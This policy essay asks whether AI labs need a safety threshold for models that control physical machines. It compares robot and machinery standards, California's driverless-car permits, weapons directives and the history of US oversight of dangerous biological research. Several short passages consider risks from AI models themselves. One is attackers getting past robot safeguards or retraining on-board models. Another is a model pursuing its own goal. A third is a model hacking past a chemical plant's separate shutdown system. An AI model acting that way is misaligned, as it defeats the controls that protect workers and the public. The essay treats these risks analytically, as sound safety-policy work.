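Companies keep their strongest language models on their own servers, where they can monitor requests and cut off a user. A robot often can't wait for a server to reply, and it may lose its connection at a critical moment. The Physical AI Safety Institute points out that makers therefore have strong incentives to put the computing on the robot, as makers of driverless cars already do. A model stored there is harder to secure, because an attacker may have the robot at home. People can sometimes get around a robot's safeguards, and if they have the model they can also try to retrain it.

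Shutting down or reconfiguring a fleet of AI-controlled machines may be slow. Alt and colleagues argue that it could require people to visit many warehouses, hospitals and homes. A permanent network connection would let the maker do it remotely, but would also give attackers a way in and raise privacy concerns. Stopping a machine isn't always safe, either. A drone falls if its motors stop, and a robot that freezes while holding a pan of hot oil is still a hazard.

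In other ways a robot is easier to stop than software. It needs charging and repair, it can be in only one place, and somebody can usually see it, whereas a stolen language model can be running on a thousand servers within an hour. Waymo was able to withdraw its service from freeways in every market at once, even though its taxis have on-board computing. Stopping a robot seems to depend on whether its maker keeps a working channel to it and the authority to use that channel. Waymo owns and operates its taxis, but the maker of a household robot may have sold it outright, and the developer of a freely downloadable robot model may not know who has it.

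### Do the hacking and weapons thresholds already cover the worst cases?

For a lab deciding whether to add a threshold, the hardest objection is probably that existing policies already cover most of the worst things machines could do. These mostly involve a weapon of mass destruction or an attack on critical systems, and several safety policies cover those. OpenAI's also covers a model that runs the weapons laboratory itself. If a model reaches one of those thresholds, the resulting safeguards protect the model's weights, the same ones that would run a crane. Perlo and colleagues think the risks of embodied AI are serious, but they accept that many of them are extensions of risks from AI without a body, and they describe the term "embodied AI" as partly a marketing technique.

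A related argument is that very capable language models will solve robotics, so AI would cross a threshold for automated research first. The Physical AI Safety Institute replies that robots might handle objects robustly before AI can do robotics research on its own. Even if they don't, the two abilities may belong to different models at different companies, and one company's safeguards on its research model don't apply to a robot model that another company trained.

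The remaining cases involve machines whose owners willingly connected the model. The model might make a mistake, pursue a goal of its own, or follow the orders of an owner who means harm. Chemical plants, the usual example, also have other protections. US process-safety rules and the EU's Seveso Directive apply to sites that hold more than set quantities of dangerous substances. Under the US rules, the operator must review a change in technology before making it, which would presumably include giving an AI model control of the valves. Many plants also keep their automatic shutdown separate from the ordinary controls, so a model with permission to move the valves might still have to hack its way past the shutdown system.

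The layers of protection at a large chemical plant considerably narrow the case for a separate threshold, but a water utility, a fleet of delivery robots or a small automated laboratory may lack them. Few advocates of physical AI safety have separated the severe accidents that such protections would stop from the ones they wouldn't. An AI lab would need that analysis to show a plausible path to severe harm.

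### Rules for robots and machinery

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025. Perlo and colleagues describe it as guidance on assessing risks, reducing them through controls and stopping functions, and certifying safe designs. It applies based on the type of machine, so a company that builds or installs an industrial robot uses it regardless of what software controls the robot. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding.

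Such a standard can work even when nobody understands the model. For example, when a worker opens the gate in a safety fence, a separate circuit can cut power to the arm regardless of what the model planned. Alt and colleagues criticize the standards for defining safety mechanically, as preventing collisions above a critical force. Most tasks that involve contact therefore need a fence, which rules out much of what makes a general-purpose robot useful. The standards also cover only harm from impact, so they miss dangers such as Alt and colleagues' example of a robot gently handing a knife to a toddler.

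The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023 to replace a directive from 2006, is binding, and under the adopted text most of it applies from 20 January 2027. It applies when somebody places a machine on the EU market or puts it into service. Perlo and colleagues note that it covers everything from materials and emergency stops to the risk of getting trapped inside a machine. The regulation also mentions machines with "self-evolving behaviour" and requires that a machine not "perform actions beyond its defined task and movement space". That is easy to check for a welding arm, but a household robot whose owner can ask it for almost anything has no obviously defined task.

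The regulation requires an outside body to assess certain high-risk products, including machine-learning systems that perform a safety function. A learned system that detects people and stops a robot arm would need this assessment. A learned planner that decides what the arm should pick up might not, although its decisions could be just as dangerous.

Connecting a model to an old machine can make the regulation apply again. If a business changes a machine after sale in a way the manufacturer had not planned for, and the change creates a new hazard that calls for significant new protection, the business can take on the manufacturer's duties. This nearly covers the case of the warehouse that adds a general-purpose model to its robot arm, but the duties fall on the warehouse and not on the company that trained the model.

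The regulation requires manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year for accident investigations, while the EU's AI Act requires at least six months for high-risk systems. Perlo and colleagues call this contradictory, though keeping the data for a year seems to satisfy both. A harder problem is that the regulation requires people to be able to correct a machine at all times, but leaves unclear whether this means intervening while the machine moves or updating it later.

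### Levels and permits for vehicles

Rules for cars depend much more on who is in charge and where the car is. SAE J3016, a classification from an engineering society, divides driving automation into levels 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a person supervises. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, but a person must take over when the system signals. At Level 4 it doesn't need a person to take over within its operational design domain, the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was built for. At Level 5 the car can drive itself without being limited to a set of conditions.

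J3016's levels matter when a law refers to them or uses the same distinctions, but J3016 itself doesn't authorize anything. Perlo and colleagues explain that under German liability law, the person in a Level 3 car still counts as the driver, while at Level 4 the vehicle's "keeper" is strictly liable for injuries. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 instead makes a designated company, typically the manufacturer or fleet operator, stand in for the driver while the car drives itself. EU drone rules require a remote pilot for every flight, so a person remains responsible even when the drone navigates on its own.

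A J3016 level also describes a system's design, not its quality, so a poor Level 4 system and an excellent one have the same level. A physical-control threshold that copied these levels would therefore measure how little a person has to do, not how much damage the machine can cause.

California, by contrast, requires permission in advance, and new places and new vehicles lead to new reviews. A company needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test or deploy driverless cars, and the DMV grants it for particular areas. The DMV enlarged Waymo's territory on 21 November 2025 (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission (2026), which oversees passenger service, ruled on a request from Waymo that covered both its additional territory and a new vehicle platform.

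Regulators can also attach conditions to a permit. Pony.ai lost its permit after an error switched off the driving system in one of its cars and the car hit barriers in the road. The DMV had restored the permit by late 2022 but required a safety driver in the car, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly.

### California takes Waymo off the freeways

In early November 2026, shortly after the three cars entered the Route 101 closure, another Waymo car appeared to try to get around a highway patrol car that was holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* quotes the department's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. Waymo said the incidents near the Route 101 site had involved no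 collisions or injuries, so the DMV acted on a pattern of near misses.

The California DMV changed where Waymo's cars may drive without a human by barring them from freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company kept its permission for city streets and planned to continue testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. To resume driverless freeway operation, Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The order covered only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in all its other markets, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*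 (Potter).

The DMV identified a setting in which Waymo's software kept failing and withdrew permission for that setting, while the same software went on driving elsewhere. It didn't have to decide whether the software was dangerous in general. A capability threshold makes such a narrow response difficult because the developer judges the model as a whole.

This was possible because the DMV had issued a permit it could amend, one company was responsible for every car, and freeways are easy to distinguish from city streets. The failures also happened in public, where other drivers filmed them. None of these conditions holds for a model that runs laboratory equipment for hundreds of customers. Its developer holds no permit for laboratories, each customer sees only its own failures, and nobody has defined which experiments are safe.

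The tasks also differ. Alt and colleagues observe that safety for a car mostly means avoiding contact, whereas a robot that cooks, cleans or lifts a patient has to touch things to do its job. A regulator can write "don't enter construction zones" into a car's permit, but "don't touch anything you shouldn't" is too vague to be a useful rule for a robot.

### Autonomous weapons

The January 2023 version of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, instead defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Senior officials must review most such weapons before formal development and again before the military fields them. Some are exempt, including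 certain supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks, and a senior official can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

Whether the directive applies depends on the job that the military gives a machine. A drone that flies itself to an area where a person picks the target may not need the extra review, while a much simpler device that picks its own target does. This is a useful precedent for a threshold because the directive uses one decision (whom or what to attack) instead of a measure of overall autonomy.

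The directive binds only the Department of Defense, so it doesn't cover a police robot, a foreign army or a criminal with a modified delivery drone. A lab that sells a general-purpose model has no duties under it either, although a military contractor might build that model into a weapon.

### Which harms remain

The table sets the main harms against the nearest rule or lab threshold.

| Harm | Nearest rule or threshold | What it leaves open |
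|---|---|---|
| An industrial robot strikes a worker | ISO 10218; EU Machinery Regulation | Robots that must touch people or work without a fence |
| A household robot makes a harmful decision without hitting anyone | General product-safety and liability law | No accepted test of a robot's decisions |
| A driverless car endangers people on the road | Driving permits in California and similar schemes elsewhere | Other machines that many owners operate in many places |
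| An automated laboratory makes a biological weapon | Weapons thresholds, especially OpenAI's | Other hazardous products; developers without such a threshold |
| A hacker takes over a fleet or a plant | Hacking thresholds at some labs | Faults, and misuse by the owner |
| A model with authorised access causes an industrial disaster | Process-safety rules for hazardous sites | Sites below the set quantities; any duty on the model's developer |
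| A US military weapon picks its own targets | Directive 3000.09 | Everyone outside the Department of Defense |

Safety rules don't prevent every accident they cover. Perlo and colleagues cite several reports of industrial injuries rising after companies brought in AI-controlled robots, even though the field has had safety standards for decades. They also doubt that the laboratories that now test a product's materials and locks could evaluate a robot that makes its own decisions. They say it isn't clear which regulator would be responsible for such robots in homes.

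Better rules for machines could close most of these gaps. Injuries in warehouses and kitchens are serious, but each accident harms only a few people, and the manufacturer or operator is usually best placed to prevent it. A safety policy that treated every such injury as a catastrophic risk would overwhelm the lab's reviewers and probably wouldn't make warehouses or kitchens safer.

The harder gap comes before anyone builds or installs a machine. Product rules apply once something is sold, and permit rules apply once someone applies to operate it, so neither applies when a developer releases a model that can run a reactor, a crane and a laboratory. The customers who later connect the model to machines seldom have the means to test what it can do. A physical-control threshold would add most where severe harm could occur without a recognised weapon or a break-in, and where only the developer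 can test the relevant ability in time. There are few convincing examples so far. Automated laboratories that make hazardous products other than weapons are one, and very large fleets of machines controlled by a single model may become another.

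## How did biosecurity decide which research was dangerous enough to review?

Since 1975, US officials and biologists have tried four ways of identifying dangerous research: matching containment to the estimated risk of an experiment, listing dangerous organisms, listing worrying kinds of result, and asking experts what an experiment was likely to produce. Most policies since 2012 combine several of these. Officials usually changed the combination after an experiment that the existing rules had missed or caught too late to matter.

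Biologists use similar techniques to develop a vaccine and to make a virus more dangerous. A rule that covers those techniques applies to nearly everyone in the field, but one limited to known dangers misses new ones. An AI lab that wanted a threshold for physical control would face much the same difficulty, because a model uses similar skills to run a harmless laboratory process and a harmful one.

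### Asilomar and graded containment

In 1974, a group of molecular biologists led by Paul Berg asked their colleagues to pause some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. Nobody knew whether an ordinary gut bacterium carrying genes from something such as a tumour virus could make people ill. In February 1975, about 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

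The scientists agreed to make containment part of an experiment's design and to match it as closely as possible to the estimated risk. They sorted experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk. They had no record of actual harm, so they based the estimates largely on where the DNA came from and what it was going into. Riskier work needed stronger barriers, which could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, such as host bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous to do with any containment they had.

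The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned these principles into the NIH Guidelines in 1976. Under the Guidelines, a researcher proposes a containment level, a biosafety committee at the institution checks it, and NIH decides a few of the hardest cases. Over the following years, NIH lowered the required containment for many experiments as evidence built up that they were safer than people had feared. It could change the requirements for one kind of experiment at a time, without settling whether recombinant DNA was dangerous in general.

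The Guidelines classify the organism separately from the work. An organism's Risk Group runs from 1, for agents that don't cause disease in healthy adults, to 4, for agents that cause serious or lethal disease and usually have no treatment or vaccine. The Risk Group is the starting point for choosing a biosafety level, also numbered 1 to 4, which describes the laboratory and its practices. The committee can raise or lower that level depending on the strain, the quantity and the procedure.

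The scope of the Guidelines has held up less well than the levels. NIH (2026) compares the current rules with a proposed replacement. The current rules apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a laboratory that grows an unmodified pathogen can fall outside them, although other safety guidance applies. The draft would add toxins, prions and unmodified agents that cause human disease. In 1976 people were worried about a new technique, and for the next fifty years the rules were limited to research that used it. A threshold limited to robot foundation models would have the same defect.

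NIH also asked in its *Request for Comment* (2026) whether Risk Groups are still a useful baseline when researchers genetically modify the agent. An organism's Risk Group gives a committee less information after the organism has been modified.

### A list of organisms

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with white-supremacist ties, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier of cultures, and prosecutors found that possessing them was not in itself a crime. Congress responded in 1996 by telling the health department to list dangerous agents, which became the select agent list, and to control their transfer. After the anthrax letters of 2001 killed five people, Congress extended the controls to possession and use.

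This is the simplest of the four tests because it depends only on whether an agent is on a list. Government officials decide what goes on the list, considering how badly an agent affects people, how contagious it is, how it spreads, and whether drugs or vaccines work against it. Anyone who wants to hold a listed agent must register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention or the Department of Agriculture, staff with access must pass an FBI check, and breaking the rules can be a crime.

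The list mostly controls who has an organism and how securely they keep it. It places few limits on what a registered laboratory does with the organism, apart from requiring prior approval for a few restricted experiments. It also tends to change in response to events. Officials added the reconstructed 1918 influenza virus in October 2005, the same month scientists announced the reconstruction.

### The Fink report's seven experiments

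In 2001, Australian researchers who were trying to control mouse populations reported that they had accidentally made a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated mice. Mousepox doesn't infect humans, so no list of dangerous human pathogens would have included it. But people worried that somebody could apply the finding to a related virus that does infect humans.

A National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink took up this kind of problem in *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). The committee proposed that experts review an experiment before it began if it would do any of the following:

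- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more virulent, or make a harmless microbe virulent
- make a pathogen easier to transmit
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen evade diagnosis or detection
- help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon

The committee called for discussion of these "experiments of concern" but did not propose banning them. It wanted university biosafety committees to review them first and refer difficult cases to a higher level. It also recommended a national advisory board, which the government set up as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

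The list identified experiments by their effects rather than by the organism involved, so it could cover organisms nobody had thought to list. It would still have missed the mousepox experiment if applied in advance, because the researchers did not expect the result. The report's categories also had no legal force, which became important seven years later.

### The ferret studies of 2011

H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, both partly funded by NIH, produced versions that passed through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in influenza research. They wanted to know whether H5N1 could cause a pandemic and what warning signs to look for in wild viruses.

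The studies matched two of Fink's categories, transmissibility and host range, about as well as any experiment could. But no binding rule had required anyone to check them against those categories beforehand. The NSABB became involved only after the teams had written up their results. In December 2011 it recommended that the journals leave out the details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and hearing more from the researchers, it reversed itself, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's, and both papers appeared in full.

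This work clearly deserved a review even without a better definition, but the definition needed to take effect before the experiment, when there were more options than publishing or suppressing the results. The NSABB's reversal is also relevant to how far policies should rely on expert judgement. Largely the same people considered the same experiments and made opposite recommendations about four months apart. They did have new information, and defenders of the process could fairly call the change learning.

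The argument over publication became an argument over whether the research should be done at all. Supporters said it would improve surveillance and vaccines. Critics thought those benefits were modest and that a laboratory escape could start the kind of pandemic the studies were meant to help prevent.

### A listed organism and a listed effect

The government issued its first policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) in March 2012, the same week as the NSABB's reversal. The Virtual Biosecurity Center's notice, *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research* (2012), says the policy's regular reviews were meant to reduce risks and to collect information for a later update, so officials evidently expected to revise their first definition.

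A project had to meet three conditions to count as DURC. It had to involve one of 15 listed agents and toxins, including H5N1, Ebola virus and the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague. It had to be likely to produce one of seven listed effects, which closely resembled Fink's, except that an item on bringing back extinct agents replaced the one on weapons. Finally, somebody had to judge that it met the general definition. *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*, a page from the US health department's preparedness office (ASPR), defines DURC as research that can be "reasonably anticipated" to provide knowledge, products or technologies that others could directly misapply to pose a significant threat.

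At first, federal agencies applied these tests to the research they funded. A companion policy in 2014 gave much of the job to universities. Researchers identified work that involved a listed agent. A university committee, called an institutional review entity, then decided whether the work met the rest of the definition and helped draw up a plan to reduce the risk.

Requiring both conditions kept the workload small. A researcher who studied none of the 15 agents could stop at the first question, and one whose work on anthrax involved none of the listed effects could stop at the next. But a dangerous project could escape review if either list had a gap. For example, it could match a listed effect exactly but use an organism that wasn't listed.

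### The 2014 pause and the 2017 framework

By this time, people were calling the disputed work "gain-of-function" research, a name that has caused problems ever since. Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* uses the term for any genetic mutation that gives an organism a new or enhanced ability. Center for Health Security (2025), a research group at Johns Hopkins University, points out that this includes a lot of work that isn't high-risk. For example, a bacterium altered to make insulin has gained a function. Officials have therefore kept adding qualifiers, such as "of concern" and, more recently, "dangerous".

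In October 2014, after several safety lapses at government laboratories unrelated to the ferret studies, the White House paused funding for a narrower group of experiments. The pause covered work that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals, or more transmissible among them, through the respiratory route. It affected 18 projects, 7 of which later received exemptions, according to Congressional Research Service (2025). The wording was probably too broad, since officials had to exempt more than a third of the projects it covered, but the exemptions let useful work continue while they looked for better wording.

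The White House published guidance for the replacement in January 2017, and the health department adopted a review framework that December, which ended the pause. The framework replaced the list of organisms with a description of what the experiment would produce. It defined a potential pandemic pathogen as one likely to be highly virulent, highly transmissible and capable of wide, uncontrollable spread among people. If a funding agency thought a proposal was reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use an enhanced version of such a pathogen, it referred the proposal to a group of officials at the health department before funding it.

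Defining dangerous research by the pathogen it would produce solved the problem of unlisted organisms, at least for pandemics, but created other problems. The pathogen had to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, so a virus that spread very easily but killed a small share of those infected might not qualify, even though it could kill millions. Surveillance and vaccine work was also exempt, even when the work would make a more dangerous pathogen. In 2023 the NSABB recommended covering moderately transmissible or virulent pathogens and ending the blanket exemptions.

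### Horsepox

In 2017, news came out that David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta had rebuilt horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox is probably extinct in nature and isn't thought to threaten people. Tonix, a US drug company, funded the project because it hoped the virus would make a safer smallpox vaccine.

Critics worried about smallpox, which was declared eradicated in 1980 and which only two laboratories officially hold. Because horsepox and smallpox are related, they reasoned that if someone could rebuild one, someone could rebuild the other, and that a published account would make this easier. Evans replied that scientists had known such a thing was possible since others synthesised poliovirus in 2002, and that pretending otherwise protected nobody. A committee at the journal that published the paper considered the dual-use question and judged that the benefits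 outweighed the risks.

The US DURC policy did not cover the horsepox project. The policy applied only to research that involved a listed agent and one of seven effects. The project met the second condition, because reconstituting an extinct agent was one of those effects, but the list included smallpox and not horsepox. Even if horsepox had been listed, the policy would not have applied, because the work took place in Canada with private money.

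Adding horsepox to the list afterwards would have closed one gap without addressing its cause. People feared the knowledge gained from rebuilding the virus, not the virus itself, and rebuilding another unlisted poxvirus would provide equally useful knowledge.

### The Boston University coronavirus

The dispute at Boston University in October 2022 was about which original virus to compare a hybrid with. Researchers there had combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant of the Covid-19 virus with the rest of an early strain, to find out which part of Omicron made it milder. The hybrid, or chimera, killed 80 per cent of infected mice, while Omicron killed none and the early strain killed all.

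Whether the researchers had made a virus more dangerous depends on which parent virus the chimera is compared with. It was far deadlier than Omicron but somewhat less deadly than the early strain. The university cited the comparison with the early strain when it said the work was not gain-of-function research. Critics answered that the early strain was no longer circulating, whereas the chimera had Omicron's ability to escape existing immunity. The 2017 framework covered enhanced pathogens but did not specify the baseline for judging enhancement.

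The mice were a type bred to be very vulnerable to the virus. The early strain killed all of them, but it killed roughly one in a hundred or fewer of the people it infected. The mouse death rates that made the headlines were good evidence about which part of the virus mattered in mice, but they were close to useless as a measure of danger to people.

The researchers had approval from the university's biosafety committee and from Boston's public health commission. NIH officials said they would have liked to hear about the plans in advance. The university answered that it had no duty to disclose the experiment and that NIH's money had paid only for tools used in the work. The 2017 review started when a funding agency noticed something in a proposal, so an experiment missing from the proposal could go without that review.

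AI evaluators face a similar baseline problem. OpenAI's "net new" criterion compares a model with the tools available in about 2021. Comparing the same model with tools from another year, or with a skilled human operator, could produce a different result.

### Two categories in 2024

Officials tried to fix the two earlier lines of policy by merging them in *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024), issued on 6 May. Category 1 succeeded DURC. It kept the test of a listed agent, a listed effect and a judgement about misuse, but expanded the list from 15 agents to every select agent, every Risk Group 4 pathogen and most Risk Group 3 pathogens. Category 2 succeeded the 2017 framework. It covered work that researchers could reasonably anticipate would produce a pathogen with enhanced pandemic potential, and it lowered the severity threshold from high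 virulence to moderate or severe disease.

The University of California's *Category 1 and Category 2 Research* shows that the two categories remained close. Like Category 1 work, Category 2 work must produce results that people could misapply, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. The university adds that Category 2 work also involves biosafety risks, and an accident could do as much harm as an attack.

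Universities still made the first decision. Under NIH's instructions for the policy, a researcher who thought a project might fit either category took it to the institution's review entity, which decided whether it belonged in Category 1, Category 2 or neither. NIH would then review the assessment.

Opinions differed on whether the broader scope was an improvement. The Center for Health Security called the policy a strong step towards preventing serious accidents and deliberate misuse, and noted that it followed more than two years of dialogue. COGR, an association of research universities, objected that it "vastly expands" the agents, toxins and experiments that need review and places substantial new burdens on researchers and administrators. The policy could both improve safety and add these burdens. It still left out horsepox, because the item on extinct pathogens covered only those with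 pandemic potential.

### The May 2025 executive order

The 2024 policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed an order telling the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace it within 120 days. Congressional Research Service (2025) found it unclear whether the older policies still governed the research that the 2024 policy would have covered. Two days after the order, NIH's *Implementation Update* settled the matter for NIH grants by withdrawing the agency's instructions for the 2024 policy and adopting the order's definition.

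The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* defines "dangerous gain-of-function research" as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or to spread. The research must also be able to cause "significant societal consequences" and must seek or achieve at least one of seven outcomes. These outcomes are almost identical to the seven effects in the 2012 policy, which limited those effects to 15 listed agents. The new definition drops that list, along with an exception for work on defeating vaccines when it had a clinical or agricultural justification.

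A list of effects written for 15 of the world's most dangerous agents now applied to any infectious agent. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which republished a Chinese magazine's account of the dispute, the government paused 40 projects in 2025 as a result, about half of them on tuberculosis. Creating resistance to a useful drug is one of the seven outcomes, and people who study drug-resistant tuberculosis have to work with resistant strains. But tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and the 2024 policy had deliberately left its bacterium out of Category 1.

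### The rule in December 2026

The replacement came out more than ten months late. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the 2024 policy and the oversight described in the 2012, 2014 and 2017 policies. It does not change the select agent rules. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) described it as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research.

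The seven outcomes are still there, with small changes:

- enhancing the agent's harmful consequences, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, whose molecules are mirror images of those in natural life
- disrupting a beneficial immune response or a vaccine
- making the agent resistant to useful drugs or other measures, or harder to detect
- making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread
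- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- generating or reconstituting an agent that is eradicated or extinct

Research that could produce an outcome on this list qualifies for review only if it could also cause "significant negative societal consequences", which means substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security or the environment. The drafters' example for public health is a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, but they don't specify a number of deaths or a dollar amount.

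The government's response depends on how likely the outcome is. If a project seeks or achieves it, or runs a "substantial risk" of doing so, the government will not fund the project. If the outcome is less certain but experts in the field would give it a "non-trivial likelihood", an independent federal board has to review the project and confirm that it does not fall into the prohibited class. If experts would consider the outcome technically possible but highly unlikely, the project needs no review. These rules in effect set two probability cut-offs without giving figures for them. The lower cut-off works somewhat like Google DeepMind's alert thresholds.

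The researcher applies the test first and must attest to the answer in writing. Unless the answer is a clear no, the researcher and the institution's review entity weigh the risks and benefits. The funding agency checks the attestation and sends doubtful projects to the federal board, which should normally give its recommendation within 90 days. The board may also audit up to a quarter of the attestations in which the researcher answered no.

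The drafters handled unexpected results better than their predecessors had. Their definition includes research that achieves a listed outcome, whether or not anyone expected it, so a federally funded researcher who got a result like the mousepox virus would now have to stop at once and tell the agency within 24 hours. But a researcher who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years.

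As of early December, researchers appear to have the definition, the prohibition and the pause, but not the instructions for getting a borderline project approved. The policy gave agencies 120 days to issue guidance, until 17 November, although an earlier passage allows 180 days, until mid-January. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps flagged projects paused until the agency has set its own requirements. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a list of regulatory changes for its researchers, still had the policy on its watchlist on 24 November and listed no NIH guidance.

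The NIH Guidelines also remain in force. According to NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*, the draft biosafety policy, which closed for comments on 19 October, will replace them only when it is final. A laboratory that modifies a select agent with NIH money must therefore follow three sets of rules, which cover what the agent is, what the experiment might do to it, and how well the room contains it.

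### The old disputes under the new definition

The definition clearly covers the ferret studies, because their purpose was to see whether a lethal virus could become transmissible among mammals. The government would therefore refuse to fund them, which some scientists would consider a loss.

The horsepox project would now fall under the seventh outcome, because the definition of a biological agent includes microbes that harm animals. It might also meet the test of consequences, because the policy's possible effects include an "information hazard", or harm from the spread of knowledge, which is close to what critics of the horsepox paper had in mind. A US university that receives federal money for life sciences would have to report such a project even if a company paid for it. A Canadian university without US funding would not have to, so the actual project could go ahead again.

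It is still unclear whether the Boston University study meets the first outcome, enhancing an agent's harmful consequences, because the definition doesn't specify the comparison. A researcher who compares the virus with Omicron would have to answer yes, while one who compares it with the early strain could answer no. The new board may settle this with its own criteria.

The policy only partly addresses automated laboratories. It exempts purely computational work, even when a model designs a new agent, unless foreign entities of concern are involved. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent. It also requires researchers to evaluate their work continuously. In the laboratory where GPT-5 chose each round of experiments, that would mean checking the model's designs before the robots started on them, because by the next morning the robots might already have run hundreds of reactions.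 The White House is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, but it has set no rule for laboratories like this one.

### The four tests compared

| Design | Exact test | Who applied it | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded containment (NIH Guidelines, from 1976) | Does the containment match the estimated risk of this agent and procedure? | Researcher and local biosafety committee; NIH for the hardest cases | Unmodified organisms; misuse of published results |
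| List of agents (select agents, from 1996) | Is the agent on the list? | Government officials write the list; laboratories register | New or unlisted organisms; most questions about what the work is for |
| List of effects (Fink report, 2004; the seven outcomes since 2012) | Would the work produce one of the listed changes? | Local committees in Fink's proposal; researchers and review entities later | Catches mild or treatable organisms when used alone; no baseline for "more" |
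| Reasonably anticipated outcome (DURC, 2012; pandemic pathogens, 2017) | Would experts expect this work to yield something that could cause serious harm? | Funding agencies, university review entities and federal reviewers | Surprises; work absent from the proposal; experts who disagree |

These designs fail in different ways, which is a good reason to combine them, but how they are combined matters a great deal. The 2012 policy covered research only if it met both an agent criterion and an effect criterion, and it missed work on horsepox. The 2025 order required an effect and a very loosely worded consequence, and it stopped tuberculosis research. NIH's graded containment does not depend on getting a single threshold right, and it has lasted the longest. But it was designed for accidents and does nothing to stop someone who reads a published paper from repeating the work elsewhere.

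### Bright lines and judgement

The best argument for a list is that people can obey it. A microbiologist can quickly find out whether she needs to register, without guessing what a committee will think, and a prosecutor can show that she should have known. A law with criminal penalties could hardly work otherwise. In *Sequence-Based Classification of Select Agents* (2010), another National Research Council committee considered whether officials could replace the list of named organisms with predictions of danger based on DNA sequence. It concluded that biologists could not make such predictions reliably and would not be able to in the foreseeable future. It suggested using sequences to define the agents already on the list more clearly.

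People who favour judgement point to what lists have missed. The NSABB adopted this view in 2023, when it recommended extending DURC review well beyond the 15 agents. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the July policy as a move from a limited list of pathogens to an approach centred on potential consequences. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at NIH, told a Senate committee that each US policy had responded to the threat people perceived at the time, but that none had been hasty. She considered the resulting oversight of pathogen research imperfect but arguably the most rigorous in the world, and thought such a system should be revised often.

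Others want a flat ban, at least on federal funding. GAO, Congress's audit office, notes a February 2025 Senate bill that would deny federal research grants to institutions that do certain gain-of-function work. It also notes bills from the following month that would instead create an independent board to approve high-risk projects. The July policy contains both ideas. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* presents the policy as "a single, clear standard" that replaces several complex and subjective ones.

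There is a single standard, but it does not seem clear. The government will not fund work that crosses the line, yet where the line falls depends on phrases such as "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences". A footnote adds that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm, so a test meant to identify danger could give different results for two equally dangerous experiments.

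Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of this research, told reporters that the policy could prove too permissive or too strict, according to Huxiu. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious-disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology (now called ASM) objected to the breadth of the categories. Huxiu reported that scientists also complained that the policy describes how to weigh risks and benefits so broadly that researchers can't easily tell in advance whether an experiment would violate it.

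Vague wording does less harm when it only determines which work gets reviewed, as in Fink's proposal, because a wrong guess just wastes some time. When the same wording can lead to a funding ban and a five-year penalty, careful researchers have reason to avoid any work close to the definition, while careless or ambitious ones can argue that their work never came close to it. The select agent list instead combines a sharp boundary with requirements that laboratories can usually meet, and work on a listed agent can usually continue once the laboratory has registered, cleared its staff and secured its samples.

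## How could a threshold for physical control be worded?

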